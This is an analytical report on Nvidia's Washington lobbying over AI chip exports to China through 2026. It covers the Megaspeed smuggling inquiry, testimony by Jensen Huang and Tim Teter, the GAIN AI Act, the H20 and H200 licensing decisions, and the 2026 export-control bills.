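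Huang had already learned in 2024 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to his testimony in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and blocked sales to the company by putting it on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. A House summary of Teter's testimony dates the block to October. Both dates are earlier than the joke, but the two men disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter said he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he found out "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

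Huang changed his position in December 2026. On December 1 he agreed under oath that some chips had gone to China, according to Meeks, and on December 3 he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies, and he says the leaks occur along that path. He still believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

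The credibility of that belief depends on how thoroughly Nvidia checked. Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have considered a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips a sign of smuggling.

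Warren says Huang lied as part of a deliberate strategy. Mast instead thinks Nvidia had the controls of "a video game chip-making company", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge of compliance, since Huang had named Teter and Teter said it wasn't him. The public evidence supports the charge of weak controls better than the charge of deliberate deceit, although the joke at CSIS is hard to reconcile with what Huang knew. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

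Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

### Tracking and shut-off requirements

Nvidia also argues that building tracking or remote shut-off into its chips would make them less secure. If one party can disable a chip remotely, an attacker who steals or copies that ability can too. Foreign buyers may also hesitate to depend on hardware that Washington could turn off.

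Nvidia's argument is much stronger against a shut-off switch than against location checks, which are the subject of the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has now developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators was designed to verify the identity and location of chips beyond the company's immediate customers. He cautioned that some customers and countries might not accept it. That is a large gap in a voluntary system, because a buyer who plans to move chips to China has the most reason to refuse. Huang's testimony weakens the technical objection to location checks but leaves the dispute over whether the law should require them.

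### State AI laws

On 3 December 2025 Huang urged Congress to oppose legislation that would let states regulate AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. His position is consistent with Finkle's earlier statement that the federal government had "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers.

TechNet, one of Nvidia's trade associations, has opposed a chatbot safety bill in Wisconsin, restrictions on data centres in Colorado and New Jersey, and a Rhode Island bill that would have let people sue AI companies for harm. TechNet says it worked on 808 bills in 2025, with a success rate of 87%. Nvidia may not share all of TechNet's positions. It also has a less direct interest in these state bills than in export policy, because most of them would apply to its customers, the companies that build or use AI systems.

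Warren told the hearing that Huang's conduct over chip exports shows why Congress should not rely on him. She expects him, like other technology executives, to keep claiming that the government should not impose meaningful rules on his business. Her argument doesn't settle whether states or Congress should write the rules, since Huang could be wrong about smuggling and still be right that 50 sets of AI laws would be a nuisance.

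### Complaints about lobbying conduct

Reuters spoke to about a dozen lawmakers, congressional aides and policy experts about how Nvidia lobbies, in a story AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia's rough-and-tumble reputation in Washington won't help it with lawmakers* (2026). Nvidia declined to discuss its lobbying strategies but answered some of the complaints.

The most detailed account comes from a named source, Sam Hammond, an AI policy specialist at the Foundation for American Innovation in Washington. After he wrote in a policy journal about chips going to China, Nvidia representatives contacted him and held a meeting that he said felt like being "called to the principal's office". When he later reposted and commented on a critical article, he said, Nvidia complained to his boss. "They tried to intimidate me," he said. An Nvidia representative who was at the meeting said the company took the allegation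 seriously and wanted information so that it could investigate. That could reasonably explain the meeting, but not a complaint to his employer. Huang has since accepted that chips do reach China.

Anonymous sources said Teter was known to berate congressional aides working on export legislation. An Nvidia spokesperson called the aides "excellent" and said, "If any felt yelled at or berated, they never told us". This is not a denial, and an aide would have had little reason to complain to Nvidia.

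In January 2026, Mast accused Nvidia of pushing a "garbage" social media campaign against a bill to let Congress oversee chip exports. Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters, which reported the accusation, gave no evidence of who organised or paid for the posts. If Mast is right, Nvidia was campaigning against congressional review a year after Finkle complained that Congress had not reviewed the diffusion rule enough.

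Huang has also been combative in public. On a podcast in September 2025 he called "China hawk", a term for people who favour a tougher policy towards China, "a badge of shame", and said such people were "not patriotic". These remarks may have hurt Nvidia more than they helped. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tighter export limits, told Reuters that Nvidia's hardball tactics were backfiring in Congress.

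Warren has also complained about Huang's private access to lawmakers. Huang offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead of testifying in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. He later had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren objected that he could not find "even an hour" to answer questions in public. The government has also put pressure on Nvidia. According to Meeks, Huang testified that the administration had asked the company to donate to the White House ballroom.

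### Nvidia's questions about the Megaspeed investigation

The most serious complaint is that Nvidia's general counsel asked federal agents about an open investigation into one of the company's customers. Much of the detail comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

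According to this summary, Teter learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met a Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, and discussed the Singaporean government's investigation of her. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, then took the matter to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

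The committees published the full 183-page transcript on 7 December, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview*. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), the two Republican chairmen praised Teter's candour but described his approach to the government as a response to Alice Huang's request for information. Mast had earlier told reporters that Teter said he did not know about the affair when he intervened.

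Democrats have concentrated more on the Commerce Department. In November, Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked it for records of Nvidia's contacts with the investigators, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). Commerce abruptly handed the investigation to the Justice Department late in 2025, after Teter had emailed the agents, according to Curi, who cites The New York Times. Teter's statement that Kessler had authorised the contact alarmed agents who were worried about undue influence. The order of events does not prove that Nvidia caused the transfer. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, so the move could have worsened Megaspeed's position.

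Teter's other dealings with Kessler raise a different problem. Around early 2026, according to the Republican summary, Kessler sent him the draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Exporters often ask customers whether licence terms are workable, but these terms were meant to protect the United States against some of the companies editing them.

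### Where the two sides part

The dispute over China's chip industry depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make. An older Nvidia chip can take a sale from Huawei only if it is better value than Huawei's own, in which case it also gives the Chinese buyer more computing power. Nvidia emphasises the sale Huawei loses, while its critics emphasise the added computing power. The requests for 3.4 million chips fit both views, since they suggest that Chinese companies still want American chips and can't get enough at home. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's exports mostly add to China's total supply. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, or would build more factories with more orders, Huang's argument is much stronger.

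Nvidia and its critics now agree that chips are being smuggled into China, but they disagree about the scale and about how much Nvidia should have noticed. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, but US and Singaporean investigators have yet to establish how many of them, if any, went to China. If smugglers move tens of thousands of chips a year, the 879,000 that the Commerce Department approved add far more to China's computing power, and licensing is the larger issue. But stricter licensing without location checks would leave much of the supply in place if smugglers move several hundred thousand.

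Companies are entitled to argue fiercely and to dispute an analyst's facts. Complaining to the analyst's employer is harder to defend because it puts pressure on the analyst's job without answering the analysis. Whether the Megaspeed inquiry was improper depends on its purpose. A supplier has good reason to ask whether it should stop selling to a suspect customer, but it should not try to find out for that customer what investigators know. Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, and he replied that one "must consider the possibility".

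## Whether the lobbying changed policy

Between May 2025 and January 2026, Nvidia got the outcome it wanted in Washington on four issues: the diffusion rule, the H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200. Its one serious defeat came in April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped H20 sales. Nvidia lobbied on all of these, but so did other companies, and the White House had its own plans. The case that Nvidia's lobbyists changed policy is strongest for the GAIN AI Act, because the decision was up to Congress, where most of them worked.

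### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to certify that American customers had priority before they could get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another arms-embargoed country. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA. The House version did not include it, so whether it survived depended on the negotiators who merge the two bills, largely in private. They can drop a provision without a recorded vote.

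According to *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* (Shanthi M, 2025), Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Nvidia had hired BGR, which has two former aides to Senator Wicker, about two months before the Senate vote.

Two of Nvidia's largest customers, Microsoft and Amazon, supported the bill Nvidia opposed. It would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Nvidia won despite spending less on lobbying that summer than either company. Amazon spent more than twice as much as Nvidia, though neither Amazon nor Microsoft devoted its whole budget to this bill.

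The White House supported Nvidia's position and in November 2025 urged members of Congress to oppose the measure. By 3 December the negotiators had left it out, and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was about to secure a "massive lobbying win".

Huang's visit to the Capitol that day probably came too late to decide the outcome, though Bloomberg presented it as the culmination of the fight. Lawmakers had already kept the measure out by 12:50 p.m. Washington time, when Bloomberg Law published *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Weeks of White House opposition better explain the result, although Nvidia's lobbyists may have helped by giving lawmakers arguments for going along with the White House.

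Banks, who sponsored GAIN, blames the lobbyists. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Banks is a credible source on the pressure his own office faced. But $5 million is roughly what Nvidia reported for all its lobbying in 2025, and the filings do not show how much of that was spent on GAIN.

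### The diffusion rule and the H20

The diffusion rule was the first policy to change. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Finkle had attacked it in January, but Microsoft and Oracle had also objected because the caps would have limited the data centres they could build abroad. The rule was also Biden's, and Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where his administration wanted to announce large AI deals. Given these other reasons, the administration would probably have dropped the rule without Nvidia's lobbying.

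The H20 is a better test of Nvidia's influence because the same administration both blocked and allowed its sale to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the chip to China now required a licence, which stopped sales there. Huang had dined at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, days earlier. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell.

In July the government promised to grant the licences after all. Huang had met Trump at the White House a few days before, so the reversal looks like a result of his personal access to the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had made the chips part of a trade deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China. These explanations could both be true, because a president looking for something to trade would be receptive to a chief executive who told him that the H20 was safe to sell.

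The administration then wanted 15% of the revenue. Teter told House members in December 2026 that Nvidia had refused "because there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). He argued that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for an export licence and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By his account, Nvidia shipped a small number of H20s and paid nothing on them, so the deal that had angered both parties in Congress brought the Treasury no money.

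The reversal did not bring Nvidia much revenue either. Shanthi M reported that H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, while China and Hong Kong had accounted for $4.03 billion in a quarter two years earlier. Lobbying in Washington could not change Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Still, $50 million is about ten times what Nvidia reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025, so even a disappointing reversal could pay for the operation.

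### The H200

On 8 December 2025, five days after the news about GAIN, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and Bloomberg described it as better than any chip China makes itself. Trump had earlier been open to selling a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, but important members of his cabinet opposed it, and the H200 was a compromise. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had long argued, like Huang, that selling more chips to China would strengthen American technology abroad.

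BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It would now consider licence applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Among other conditions, the rule required testing in the United States and limited China's share of the chips. Exporters also had to certify that the sales would not leave American buyers short, so a weaker form of the GAIN AI Act survived in the regulations. This matters to Nvidia because BIS can relax a rule without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

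Trump wanted 25% of the revenue from the H200, and the administration found a legal way to collect it by imposing a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Teter described the president as "casting around" over the rate, asking what would happen at 5, 10, 15 or 25%. By Teter's account, Huang's role was to explain what each rate would do to the business.

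Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 export licences faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This is evidence that the department was eager to approve sales, but it does not show who influenced it. Kessler may have been carrying out the president's decision.

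Faisal reported that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Chinese companies and the H200 conditions

Nvidia's most direct known role in writing policy was on the security conditions for these sales. Kessler sent Teter the draft conditions, and Teter relayed Chinese companies' edits to US agencies on a call. The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Teter may have consulted Tencent and Baidu in addition to Alibaba and ByteDance.

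The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to route H200 sales through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports have described as Chinese front companies. When lawmakers raised reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, Teter, a lawyer negotiating the security conditions, questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. But if buyers are vetted to keep chips away from the Chinese military, the conditions need to prevent approved companies from transferring chips to unapproved ones inside China.

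The committee majority titled its account "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions", which goes further than the facts below it. The companies proposed edits and Teter relayed them, but the summary identifies no edit that the government accepted. To know whether the companies helped write the conditions, one would have to compare Kessler's draft with the final licences.

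Teter says in his defence that he was assisting Kessler, who sent the draft and asked him to join the call. If that is right, much of the responsibility belongs to the Commerce Department, which could have consulted the Chinese buyers itself or not consulted them at all. Gooding reported that Newsweek had asked Nvidia and the White House for comment on the testimony. The White House had sent Teter's lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. Teter said he had not read it and that it did not limit his answers.

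The episode let Nvidia, and its customers through Nvidia, comment on the terms of sale. No member of Congress is known to have had the same chance.

### The bills of 2026

Congress took up chip exports again in 2026, with more bills, and this time Nvidia has not kept them out of the defence package.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to put it in the NDAA |
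| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Leaders agreed to put it in the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls | Leaders agreed to put it in the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreign use of controlled chips over a network | Not one of the three bills, but AI OVERWATCH now has language on the same problem |

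The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill addresses Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad and so don't need to import chips. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs the remote-access language now in AI OVERWATCH.

Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee has authority over export controls, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. He withheld it until 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The endorsement did not make the bills law, and in remarks his office released on 6 December, Banks was still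 urging the Senate to pass them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

The Chip Security Act took the longest. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and said the technology for tracking chips already existed. The SIA opposed it in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

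Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. If he is right, Nvidia let its trade association make a public argument that its own specialists did not believe. But the bill allows several methods, including inspections, company attestations and chips that signal their own location, so an engineer could honestly have found some easy and others doubtful.

### Money, access and trade policy

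If spending drove the decisions, one would expect the money to come first. Mostly it did not.

| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia | Nvidia's spending that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement stops H20 sales | Defeat | $620,000 |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the diffusion rule | Win | $620,000 |
| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | Win | $1.9 million |
| December 2025 | Negotiators leave out GAIN | Win | About $1.4 million |
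| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Win | About $1.4 million |
| January 2026 | BIS issues the H200 rule | Win | $1.29 million |

The administration dropped the diffusion rule in the quarter of 2025 when Nvidia spent the least on lobbying. The H20 reversal came two weeks into the quarter when Nvidia spent the most, before it had hired Vogel or BGR, so most of that quarter's spending can't have contributed. The timing fits an effect on GAIN much better, since Nvidia spent heavily while the defence bill was pending. But companies also spend more when they feel threatened, whether or not the spending works, and six decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

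Huang's access to Trump explains more of the executive decisions. Reuters, in the story AsiaOne carried, said his rapport with the president helped win approval for billions of dollars in chip sales to China. The H20 ban is harder to explain this way, because it came almost immediately after a dinner with Trump.

In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cited sources who said that Trump had approved action to curb the sales three times and that Lutnick had stalled it, including after a confrontation in the Oval Office. If so, Trump's friendship does not deserve all the credit, and Nvidia's most useful ally was at the Commerce Department. Sources told CBS News that Lutnick was among the officials Teter called so often. Those calls may have influenced him, but he could equally have been protecting a trade policy he already believed in. Both stories rest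 on anonymous sources, and neither establishes what Teter and Lutnick said to each other.

Trade policy explains several of the same decisions without any lobbying. The administration used chips to bargain with Beijing, which wants the restrictions lifted though it discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. When the Senate moved three export-control measures into the defence bill in July 2026, China called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats were worried enough about a concession to hold a news conference when Trump met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

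Support from other companies is the weakest explanation. Microsoft sided with Nvidia on the diffusion rule and against it on GAIN, and Nvidia won both times. The White House sided with Nvidia in all its wins and against it in its one defeat, so the administration's position is the best predictor of the result. Lobbying may still have mattered, because Huang and Teter spent much of their effort trying to shape that position. Sacks and Huang made nearly the same argument for exports, and it is hard to tell from outside whether one persuaded the other or they agreed from the start.

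### Backlash

Nvidia's wins in 2025 also gave its opponents a reason to try again. Republicans and Democrats had put AI OVERWATCH in the Senate's defence bill four months before Huang's relationship with Alice Huang became public, so the opposition predated the scandal, but the scandal made Nvidia harder to defend. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment", and MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the company would no longer be able to block bills as it once had.

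The Republican chairmen who questioned Huang accused him of "willful blindness" about national security and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Warren has asked the Commerce Department to suspend Nvidia's licences for China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain with Congress.

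Most voters also seem to support strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. In a survey for the Reagan National Defense Forum, 57% supported such limits and 36% opposed them. Banks gave the figure as "over 60 per cent" in his speech, perhaps confusing it with a separate question on priorities in chip trade, where 64% put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

Nvidia has begun to make concessions. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first interview in Congress, it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tracking software, so that the government could audit where the chips are. This partly meets what the Chip Security Act would require.

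The inquiries will continue under new committee chairs. Meeks is in line to lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2027, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation in November into the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Democrats could only request documents while in the minority, but from January their chairs will be able to subpoena emails and call records between Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Those records could show whether Teter's calls to Lutnick and Kessler changed any decisions.
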